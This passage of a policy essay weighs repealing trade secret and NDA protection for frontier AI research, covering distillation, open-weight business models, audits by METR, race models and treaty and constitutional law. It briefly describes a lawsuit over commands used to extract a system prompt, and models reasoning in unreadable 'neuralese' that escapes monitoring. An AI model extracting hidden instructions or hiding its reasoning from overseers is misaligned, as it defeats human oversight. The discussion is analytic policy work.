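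The answers need not cost much. If each one were 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the price were $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers would cost $390,000. The real lengths and prices may have been several times higher, but the total would still be small next to MiniMax's $141 million of research computing. The copier would also need a capable model to train, and the copy would usually be worse than the original at tasks the answers did not cover.

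A company that wanted to stop this with trade secret law would have to identify the secret the rival took. The rival never sees the weights, and the company itself sells the answers. The company would also have to show that the rival used improper means, and breaking the terms of use may not be enough to make reverse engineering improper.

In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, the maker of an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions sued a competitor. OpenEvidence accused a Pathway founder of using another health professional's credentials to access the system, then typing commands designed to make it reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions for how the model should behave. A system prompt is a specific text that a company can keep from its customers, and using false credentials looks like misrepresentation, which the statute lists as an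 improper means. Secrecy and improper means are both harder to show in ordinary distillation, because the copier collects answers that the system was meant to give and may have opened its account honestly.

An older ruling helps the AI companies more. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a website. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals held that this could be misappropriation of the database behind the quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A company might argue that millions of a model's answers similarly reveal something that no single answer does. But the quotes were part of the database, whereas a model's answers are not part of its weights.

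If trade secret law does not cover distillation, repealing it would not make distillation easier. Companies would still have their terms of use, unless a legislature voided those too, and they could still close suspicious accounts or limit how much a customer sees. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Distillation threatens the returns from research, but that is a weak reason to keep a law that may not cover it. An American judgment is also hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are in China.

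### Companies that give their models away

Several companies spend large sums on models and then release the weights, which would make little sense if they could not recover their costs without secrecy. DeepSeek also describes its methods in detail. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model set out the architecture and much of the training method, though not the training data, and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million. By the report's own account, that figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which are the costs that matter most here.

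These companies "still make money in a number of ways", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American. Most customers would rather pay to use a model on somebody else's servers than run it themselves, and Moonshot, for example, sells access to its own models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists five sources of income for Chinese AI companies: consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and extra sales of cloud computing or advertising. Google gave away TensorFlow because people who used it might rent more of its computers, and a company with a large cloud business can give away a model for the same reason.

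Giving models away does not yet bring in much money. China's six leading AI companies, most of which release weights, earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax took in $53 million and spent $314 million. Z.ai took in $27 million in the first half of that year and spent $312 million. Anyone can host an open-weight model and sell access to it without having paid for the research, so the developer struggles to charge much more than the computing costs. Axios reports that such models can be up to 50 times cheaper to use, which benefits customers but makes research costs harder to recover.

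Investors mostly pay for the difference. MiniMax and Z.ai raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a $74 billion valuation in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that could pay for its early research from trading profits. Stanford HAI also points to support from the Chinese government, and said in December 2025 that it was uncertain whether these business strategies would last.

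The investors may expect the companies to become less open once they have enough customers, as OpenAI did. If so, the companies will still use secrecy to recover the cost of the research, just later. But American investors are also backing this approach. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released an open-weight model designed for customers to adapt to their own needs.

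A defender of secrecy could reply that open-weight companies can afford to be open only because they follow others. They learn from frontier models through distillation, rumours and the mere knowledge that something is possible, and secretive companies paid for those discoveries. This is clearly partly true, given the 13 million exchanges, but some of the followers also publish discoveries of their own. In 2024 DeepSeek described a new form of attention (the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other) that greatly reduced the memory a model needs while answering, and other developers could use it for free.

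The open-weight companies therefore show that a business can pay for useful research, publish it and attract large investments, but not that it could support the most expensive research in the field. None of them has yet had to, and their combined revenue would not cover what Anthropic alone spends.

### Would less private investment be a loss?

Even if repeal reduced private spending on AI research, some of the lost spending would matter little, because rival laboratories repeat each other's work. If five companies each spend $200 million looking for the same method, they spend $1 billion in total, when $200 million could have been enough if one of them had published it. Each company also pays to test approaches that its rivals have already found don't work.

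A method is also more useful if more companies have it. Suppose six companies together find 30 useful methods a year, and each method reaches three of the six through job changes and independent discovery before it goes out of date. That makes 90 uses. If the companies published everything, each method would reach all six, so 15 methods would give 90 uses. Complete openness would therefore be better for technical progress as long as it reduced discoveries by less than half.

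But repeal would not bring complete openness, because companies would tighten their security and tell fewer people. If each method reached four companies instead of three, a fall of only a quarter in the number of discoveries would cancel the benefit. If the extra security kept the number of companies at three, any fall in discoveries would be a loss. The argument that openness makes up for lower investment therefore supports a duty to publish much better than it supports repeal. These figures are invented, and the comparison depends on more technical progress being good, which people who worry about AI safety may not accept.

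Repeal could also change what companies spend money on. Rivals can copy a training method but not a data centre, so a company that cannot protect its methods has a reason to put more of its budget into chips. It might then make progress mainly by training larger models, which would make it even harder for universities and small companies to compete. But a company with enormous data centres gains a great deal from any method that uses them more efficiently, even if rivals soon learn it. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments give it a strong reason to keep looking for such methods.

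*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Investors might pay less if the law stopped protecting the company's secrets, but they are also paying for its customers, computers and staff, so most of this money probably doesn't depend on trade secret law.

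### Could public money replace it?

Governments already pay for a lot of research on the condition that the researchers publish it, so nobody has to recover the cost from sales. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training code and data. They disclosed more than DeepSeek does and far more than OpenAI does. But Apertus was much less capable than the leading commercial models of its time.

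Public money could not easily replace what frontier companies spend. The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, has a budget of about $9 billion a year for all the fields it supports. Anthropic spends more than that on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Public laboratories would also struggle to hire, since researchers who move to industry earn far more than those who stay at universities.

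However, a government would need to replace only the research that companies gave up because of repeal. Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, who would keep paying for it. An extra $1 billion a year would equal about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. It would pay for many small experiments on training methods and a few large ones to check that the results hold for bigger models. That is expensive, but a rich country could afford it, and the results would be open from the start.

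A government could also pay companies to publish. In the worked example, a company that publishes its method earns $50 million before rivals catch up. Under current law, secrecy is worth $244 million, so the government would have to offer at least $194 million for the company to publish. After repeal, guarded secrecy is worth only $191 million, so $141 million would make publishing the better choice, but the company would need $150 million to recover the $200 million it spent on research. Repeal would therefore save the government $44 million on this method, at the company's expense.

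The company would have to know about the payment before it started the research, and the government would have to judge a method's worth without relying on the company's word. A company could exaggerate its costs, or collect $150 million for something its rivals were about to publish anyway. The government could pay only after others had used the method and confirmed that it saved money, as some prizes do. This would prevent most of the waste, but the company would bear the risk of failure until it was paid, so it would want a larger prize.

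## Would open research make AI development safer or more dangerous?

The economic arguments in the last section mostly assumed that faster technical progress is a benefit. Many people who work on AI safety disagree, because they fear that companies will soon build systems nobody can control, or that whoever owns the best systems will gain far too much power. Some of them want companies to publish nearly everything so that outsiders can spot the dangers, while others want companies to guard their methods much more closely than they do now.

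### Total research transparency

The proposal to make nearly all frontier AI research public, called total research transparency, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, which delays superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

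Companies would keep their data centres but would have to separate customer services from research. Some data centres would only run approved models for customers, and only the models' answers could leave them. All training and experiments would take place in research data centres, which would divide their information into three databases. The first would hold model weights, some training data and some training settings, none of which humans could view directly. The second would hold everything else, including code and AI systems' written reasoning, and people could read it directly only on site. The third would be a public record of everything that entered or left the centre.

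Anyone could ask an AI system inside the centre to search the second database and write a report, which would then appear in the public record. Anyone could also buy computing time there and run experiments on a half-trained model, as the company's own staff do.

To stop thieves from copying model weights, the plan limits all data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for space on the connection. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take more than eleven days to send, even if the thieves won every auction, and the public record would contain a copy of whatever they sent. A two-sentence description of a training trick would get through almost instantly. The limit therefore protects large files but not ideas, as the group intends.

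Total research transparency is a duty to publish, which two governments would enforce with auditors and monitoring equipment. Repealing trade secret law and ending NDA enforcement would not open data centres to inspection, limit the pace of AI development or make model weights more secure. Someone could therefore support total research transparency for safety reasons and still oppose repeal.

### How much would leak?

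The AI Futures Project compared total transparency with three alternatives and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Option | How it works | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public can see nearly all research | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors work inside a secure area and publish partly redacted reports | About 47% |
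| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay inside and cannot send information out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Governments ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power | No new methods to leak |

The group calls these very rough guesses, says it has no security expertise, and does not say over what period the leaks would happen. The first figure is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay hidden. Almost half would still leak under filtered transparency because researchers remember ideas after they leave work.

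If the guesses are about right, moving from filtered to total transparency would increase leaks by 20 percentage points. The group accepts this because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret AI projects. Someone more worried about secret AI projects could accept the same figures and choose algorithmic security. The group also says the rest of its plan could work with filtered transparency.

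No one has estimated how much AI research leaks under current law, which is the right comparison for repeal. If rivals already learn most methods within a year, repeal would have little effect on safety.

### What outsiders could do with the research

Governments that want to regulate frontier AI currently have to rely heavily on the companies' own experts, who know the most about the latest models but also have the most to lose from strict rules. If the research were public, university scientists and rival companies could look for mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe. Judges and journalists could check whether a regulator had treated a company fairly. More people could also work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), because most researchers outside the leading companies cannot currently study the newest models properly.

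Publication would also help other companies and countries catch up, so none could easily get far ahead. A company or government would find it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to it, because the training would leave public records. But those records would be incomplete. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies to a critic who works on policy at Google DeepMind. In the discussion under it, one of the group's members conceded that outsiders could fully check the training data only with the help of AI systems. A researcher in the same discussion said that if he had to audit a model today, he would rather have its weights than its code and data.

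Total transparency could also make racing less rewarding. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. A model might become more capable if it reasoned in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. Each company has a reason to try this in case a rival does. If all research were public, a company could see that no rival was trying it, and would have to share the method immediately if its own attempt succeeded. This argument depends partly on the plan's regulators, who could ban the method. Without them, publishing a successful version of neuralese would let every other company use it.

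The group admits that total transparency might also discourage some safety research. A company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it could not hide the results.

### What METR could not publish

The evaluation group METR has found it hard to study these risks under current rules. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that the group sent the companies questionnaires and had to justify each question by showing how it related to the risk.

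METR could ask whether the companies' models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said they did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a danger that nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. When METR could talk to other experts, they raised many points it had not considered.

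The companies removed little from the published version of that report. METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. These findings are important for understanding AI risk, but Anthropic redacted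 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He thought her reasoning added to concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety", and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

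Anthropic's explanation could be both sincere and commercially convenient, as OpenAI's was when it withheld the details of GPT-4. A method that speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and those that used it might also take more risks. Nobody outside Anthropic can judge how much of the redacted material needed to stay secret.

However, METR did see the evidence, and this made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An auditor can therefore challenge a company without making that company's methods public. This is a good argument for giving auditors access, but not, by itself, for publishing the methods.

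*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives three reasons why auditors should still publish as much of their evidence as they can. First, companies mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Second, scientists outside the industry have less to gain from moving quickly, so they may weigh speed against safety differently. Third, readers can judge an evaluator's work only if they can see the evidence it relied on, so publishing that evidence makes it harder for companies to choose friendly evaluators.

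Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some intellectual property out of what they publish. If abolition stopped courts from enforcing agreements like the one between METR and Anthropic, METR could publish everything it had already seen, but Anthropic would have a strong reason not to show METR anything else.

### The case for keeping methods secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that algorithmic secrets were among America's most important national security assets. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, so keeping two years of advances secret would be equivalent to having about ten times as much computing power. American export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, but he thought the United States was losing this advantage by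 letting its methods leak.

The same calculation applies to any project that hides from regulators. If a group secretly runs 10,000 chips and learns methods that make each chip ten times as useful, it can do what would have taken 100,000 chips, and inspectors would find its data centre harder to detect than one with 100,000 chips. The AI Futures Project accepts that leaks would help secret projects in this way, which is why it wants regulators to stop companies from developing dangerous methods. Repeal would spread the methods without limiting what companies develop.

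Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only a few dozen people in a laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough, and their employer can vet and monitor them. He pointed to trading firms that keep their advantage even though an employee could reveal their secrets in an hour's conversation. But he also believed that companies would need government help to stop the most determined foreign spies.

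His historical example was nuclear fission. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could be used in a reactor, and the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade him not to publish them. German physicists made a less accurate measurement, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German programme, but a single unpublished result can clearly matter. The later history of the bomb is less encouraging for supporters of secrecy, because the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept most of Congress from overseeing it but did not stop Soviet spies from obtaining many of its designs.

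More recent events do not settle the argument either. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead of China if they could protect their secrets. By 2026, the gap in published capabilities seemed to be three months to a year. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, but Chinese companies have also learned from distillation and made discoveries of their own. Better protection of American methods would not have prevented either.

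Civil trade secret law does little to prevent foreign espionage, because a lawsuit will not deter an intelligence service and security measures do not depend on civil claims. Criminal law matters more. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. Repealing the criminal offences too would make such cases harder to bring, especially if the employee memorised a method and copied no files. A legislature could avoid this by keeping the offence of economic espionage on behalf of a foreign government.

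Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication. A government can later order companies to publish methods they have kept secret, but it cannot make published methods secret again. This is a good reason to delay publishing anything that might be very dangerous. The reason is weaker for methods that rivals will soon discover anyway, and delay can itself be harmful if outsiders would have spotted a danger in the meantime.

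Some critics want researchers to share even less than they do now. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan wanted to stop researchers from passing on new discoveries, and ideally to dissolve the laboratories, because he thought further progress would almost certainly end in disaster. The group replied that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to understand the risks, and that restricting speech has well-known costs. But it was open to stricter measures if politicians supported them, and thought a shutdown might even be better than its own plan. Anyone who thinks further progress is that dangerous should probably oppose abolishing trade secret protection and NDAs, unless they expect abolition to stop most research.

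Krier objected that the plan would give governments dangerous control over research and weaken companies' property rights. The AI Futures Project replied that the American government can already block a company's models or take over much of its work, and that transparency would at least let the public see how it used these powers. That answer is reasonable if the government publishes what it knows, but a government that wanted to abuse the system would have a strong reason to withhold that information.

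### Does sharing speed up research or slow it down?

Much of this disagreement is about how openness affects the pace of progress. Research speeds up when companies reuse each other's methods, but it may slow down if they earn less from each discovery.

Krier warned that forcing companies to disclose their methods would damage their incentive to find new ones. The AI Futures Project agreed, but called this "a feature, not a bug" because it wants to limit algorithmic progress. In the example of six companies in the previous section, complete openness speeds up progress unless it cuts discoveries by more than half. An economist would hope to avoid a cut that large, but someone who wants AI to develop more slowly would hope for one.

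The two effects would also arrive at different times. Companies could start using each other's existing methods within months of repeal, but their research budgets would probably adjust more slowly because they have already hired researchers and signed contracts for computers. Repeal might therefore speed up progress for a year or two, even if it eventually slowed progress down. The first effect should matter most to people who expect the most dangerous systems to arrive within a few years.

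AI that does research probably makes this initial acceleration larger. If AI agents make experiments cheaper, a smaller reward would justify each one, so losing secrecy would deter less research. The most valuable secrets may also now be ways of automating research. Anything a company published about these could speed up research at other companies, including those that are careless about safety.

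However, Krier, citing Epoch AI, says that algorithmic improvements have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018. If so, publishing methods would help rivals less, because most could not afford enough chips to catch up. It would also reduce a large company's lead by less, so both the hopes and the fears about openness would be somewhat exaggerated.

### A model of the race

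Open research could make companies more or less careful, as well as changing the pace of progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team starts with a certain capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its level of care. The fastest team wins, and its level of care is the chance that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

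Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a level of care *s*. The follower can overtake only if its own level of care is below *s* − *d*, so its chance of winning safely would be slightly less than that. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s* from the leader's victory. It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to:

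*s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader wants its AI to be as safe as possible but does not want to lose the race, so it sets its level of care at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. The leader can be careful without losing if it is far ahead or if the teams do not much mind who wins.

Publishing methods would probably shrink the lead, because the follower could copy what the leader knows. If this also made winning matter less, enmity would fall. The table shows how much depends on that fall in enmity.

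| | Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Chance that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods stay secret | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Teams share methods, enmity stays the same | 0.1 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Teams share methods, enmity falls a lot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Teams share methods, enmity falls even further | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

In this version of the model, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. An agreement between the United States and China might do that, since each side could see what the other was doing and would have less reason to fear the other winning. Repeal probably would not, because companies would learn more of each other's methods but still compete for the same customers, and the two governments would not trust each other any more.

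In the model, openness about who is ahead can also be dangerous, even if nobody reveals a method. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, both choose a level of care of one half, so the winner's AI is safe half the time. If everyone knows both capabilities, it is safe only a third of the time on average, because a leader that knows the race is close cuts back on safety. Frontier companies already know roughly how they compare from each other's products, though, so more openness about capabilities may not change much in practice.

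These results depend heavily on the model's simplicity. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which no regulator or member of the public can notice a team cutting corners and stop it. Total research transparency is meant to make that oversight possible, so the model leaves out the main benefit of transparency. The model describes the effects of repeal somewhat better, because repeal would not create any new oversight. The model also leaves out secret projects and the speed of research, and the figures in the table are invented.

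### Publishing safety findings is different

In the race model, a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of care. If somebody published a technique that halved the speed lost, the leader could be twice as careful and still win. In the second row of the table, the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 12.5% to 25%. Sharing safety techniques can therefore make a race safer even when sharing capability methods makes it more dangerous.

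Companies can already publish their safety research, but *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, found that frontier companies keep at least some of it to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it published most of its research on the gravest risks. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled meeting resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Two researchers at Anthropic described a good deal of freedom to publish, although writing a paper takes time away from other work.

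The essay suggests that time pressure and modest results explain most of the unpublished work, but companies may also have less innocent reasons. A safety technique can be a selling point, and a company that publishes one and then decides it is too expensive to use invites criticism. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The essay cites a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry. They found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

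Some safety findings should stay private, at least for a while. Publishing detailed instructions for defeating a released model's safeguards would help criminals before the company could fix the problem. Other findings are hard to classify because they can make models both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. The technique began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which brought in money to build more capable models. Research into how a model works internally can likewise reveal ways to make it more efficient.

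METR's report on Anthropic is an even harder case. The finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of improvement is clearly relevant to safety, and Anthropic let METR publish it. But the evidence apparently included details that could help a competitor achieve the same speedup. A company can often warn about a model without revealing its methods, for example by saying what an unreleased model can do but not how it was trained. However, it may be impossible to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check the warning without also revealing some of those methods.

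Repeal would apply to safety findings and capability methods alike, but it would do most to release short, valuable training methods, which are also the most likely to speed up a rival or a secret project. A company that has left a safety finding unpublished because nobody had time to write it up, or because it would look bad, would still have those reasons after repeal. If NDAs were also unenforceable, an employee could reveal the finding without fear of a lawsuit, but whistleblower protection could achieve much of that without releasing the training methods.

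## Could a government lawfully abolish these protections?

Treaties are the main legal obstacle to repealing trade secret protection, and the US Constitution is the main obstacle to a US law requiring publication. Refusing to enforce NDAs is legally the easiest of the three policies, at least for future contracts.

### What the treaties require

The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) requires members to protect trade secrets. Article 39 calls them "undisclosed information" and defines them much as American law does. Their holders must be able to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing them "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Under a footnote, this phrase covers at least breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing others to commit a breach. It also covers a company that acquires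 a secret when it knows, or is grossly negligent in not knowing, that the secret came from such a breach.

In the earlier example, an engineer takes a two-sentence training trick to a rival. If her country had both repealed trade secret law and stopped enforcing NDAs, her old employer would have no remedy, and the country would almost certainly be violating Article 39. Repealing trade secret law alone is less clearly a violation. Kilic explains that American negotiators wanted TRIPS to recognise trade secrets as property, but the drafters based Article 39 on unfair competition instead. A country therefore has to offer some remedy against dishonest practices, but can choose which branch of law provides it. Contract law might be enough against the engineer, but it would not always give her old employer a claim against a rival that knew she was breaking her promise.

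A country that stopped enforcing NDAs but kept trade secret law would probably comply with TRIPS, because employers could still sue over anything that met the treaty's definition. A law requiring companies to publish may also be compatible with Article 39, because the article protects companies from dishonest competitors, and a company that publishes because the law requires it has not been harmed by one. The article's limits on what governments may do with data they demand from companies cover only new medicines and farm chemicals. TRIPS therefore seems to give governments more freedom to require publication than to remove legal remedies for leaks.

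Limiting repeal to AI would still conflict with TRIPS, because Article 39 covers secrets in every field. TRIPS allows limited exceptions to patents and copyright but has no such clause for trade secrets. It lets governments promote the public interest in sectors vital to their development, but only in ways consistent with the rest of the agreement. It also has a security exception for situations such as war or an emergency in international relations, but it would be strange to invoke national security to remove protection from secrets.

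Another member could complain to the WTO and, if it won, might get permission to retaliate. In 2007 WTO arbitrators decided that Antigua and Barbuda could stop protecting up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property, because the United States had not complied with a ruling on online gambling. Retaliation over frontier AI could be much larger, but it might never happen. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a government that loses a case can now stall it by appealing. The political damage to the United States may be greater, since it would find it hard to accuse other countries of taking its companies' secrets after repealing its own law.

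American courts would apply a repeal even if it broke TRIPS, because Congress has provided that federal statutes prevail over WTO agreements. Members of the European Union have less freedom. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), the Trade Secrets Directive, requires them to make civil redress available against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose trade secrets. Members may give more protection than the directive requires, but not less. If France repealed its law for AI, the European Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The EU would have to amend the directive before a member could lawfully repeal its law, and the EU would still have its own obligations under TRIPS. The directive does allow national laws that make companies disclose secrets in the public interest.

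### When does the government have to pay?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on how it applies to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. A law that Congress amended in 1978 let the EPA use this data when it considered competitors' applications and release much of it to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its trade secrets.

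The Court held that a trade secret is property under the Takings Clause if state law treats it as property. Whether the government had taken it depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Lawyers call this a reasonable investment-backed expectation, and a company's mere hope of secrecy does not qualify. The answer changed with the law:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said then | Could disclosure be a taking? |
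|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

The Court did not block the law even for the middle period. Monsanto would have to seek compensation first from its competitors, through arbitration, and then from the government if arbitration did not provide enough.

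A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco manufacturers to report the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and let the state publish them if that could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this would be a taking. The state had never promised secrecy, but as Hattingh explains, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from a long tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. The court also found that the law was not well designed to protect health, and that permission to sell a legal product was not a substantial enough benefit to exchange for the secrets, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002). The judges who reached this result had different reasons, as Holland & Knight (2004) noted, so the case is a weaker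 guide than *Monsanto*.

The two cases are hard to reconcile, because Monsanto also received little more than permission to sell its product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling food across state lines is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for people's property. The Court said *Monsanto* was different because it concerned hazardous substances and information about their hazards. A government that required publication as a condition of selling AI models would therefore want to show that the models are dangerous and that the information concerns the danger. It could probably do this for the results of safety tests, but not for a technique that makes training a tenth cheaper.

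### Future secrets and existing ones

A legislature has much more freedom over future secrets. Suppose Congress passed a statute barring trade secret suits over AI methods discovered after 1 January 2028. A company that discovered one in 2029 would be in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because it would have known the rules before it invested. It could argue from *Reilly* that American companies have always been able to rely on trade secret law, but a clear statute passed years in advance should usually defeat that argument.

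Repeal for existing secrets is harder to classify. The government would publish nothing, and companies could still keep their methods secret. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and after repeal companies could exclude others only by practical means. AI companies have also had a federal right to sue since 2016, which is good evidence that they had a reasonable expectation of protection. In the earlier worked example, repeal cost a company $53 million on one method, even after it had paid for better security. If a court awarded that much for each of 100 methods, the government would owe $5.3 billion. A duty to publish existing methods would be legally riskier than repeal, because it would destroy the secrets completely.

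Congress could avoid paying most of this compensation by delaying the repeal. If it took effect three years after it passed, many of today's training methods would be worthless by then. Permanently exempting existing secrets would be harder, because courts would have to decide when a company had discovered each method, and many methods develop gradually from older ones.

The Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", which limits their power to cancel NDAs that people have already signed. Courts allow exceptions for reasonable laws with a legitimate public purpose. The clause does not bind Congress, and it does not prevent states from banning future NDAs.

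### xAI's challenge in California

xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, is the current test of how far a state can go. The company says the law would destroy its trade secrets. The law covers at least twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain and how the developer cleaned them. It applies to models released since the start of 2022, almost three years before the law was enacted.

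In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too abstract. The company had argued that differences between datasets matter to competitors, but had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. xAI may be able to fix this with more evidence. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

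Hattingh doubts xAI's boldest argument, that the law is an outright seizure of its property, and knows of no case where anyone has won a trade secret claim on that basis. The retroactive part of the law is easier to attack, because a company can avoid future disclosures by leaving the California market but cannot undo having offered a model in 2023.

Even if California wins, the ruling may do little to settle whether a government could require companies to publish research. The law does not require them to publish model weights or source code, as the advocacy group CAIDP noted in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The main weakness in xAI's case so far is that it has not shown that a summary would reveal a real secret. A company ordered to publish its exact data mixture would have no difficulty showing that the order would reveal one.

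Hattingh also argues that legislatures should act early, because AI companies have not yet had time to build expectations like those of the tobacco companies. If new laws keep exempting trade secrets, companies will have a better claim to compensation when a later law does not exempt them.

### Can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Repealing trade secret protection or declining to enforce NDAs would not force anyone to speak, so the limit on compelled speech is a problem only for a duty to publish.

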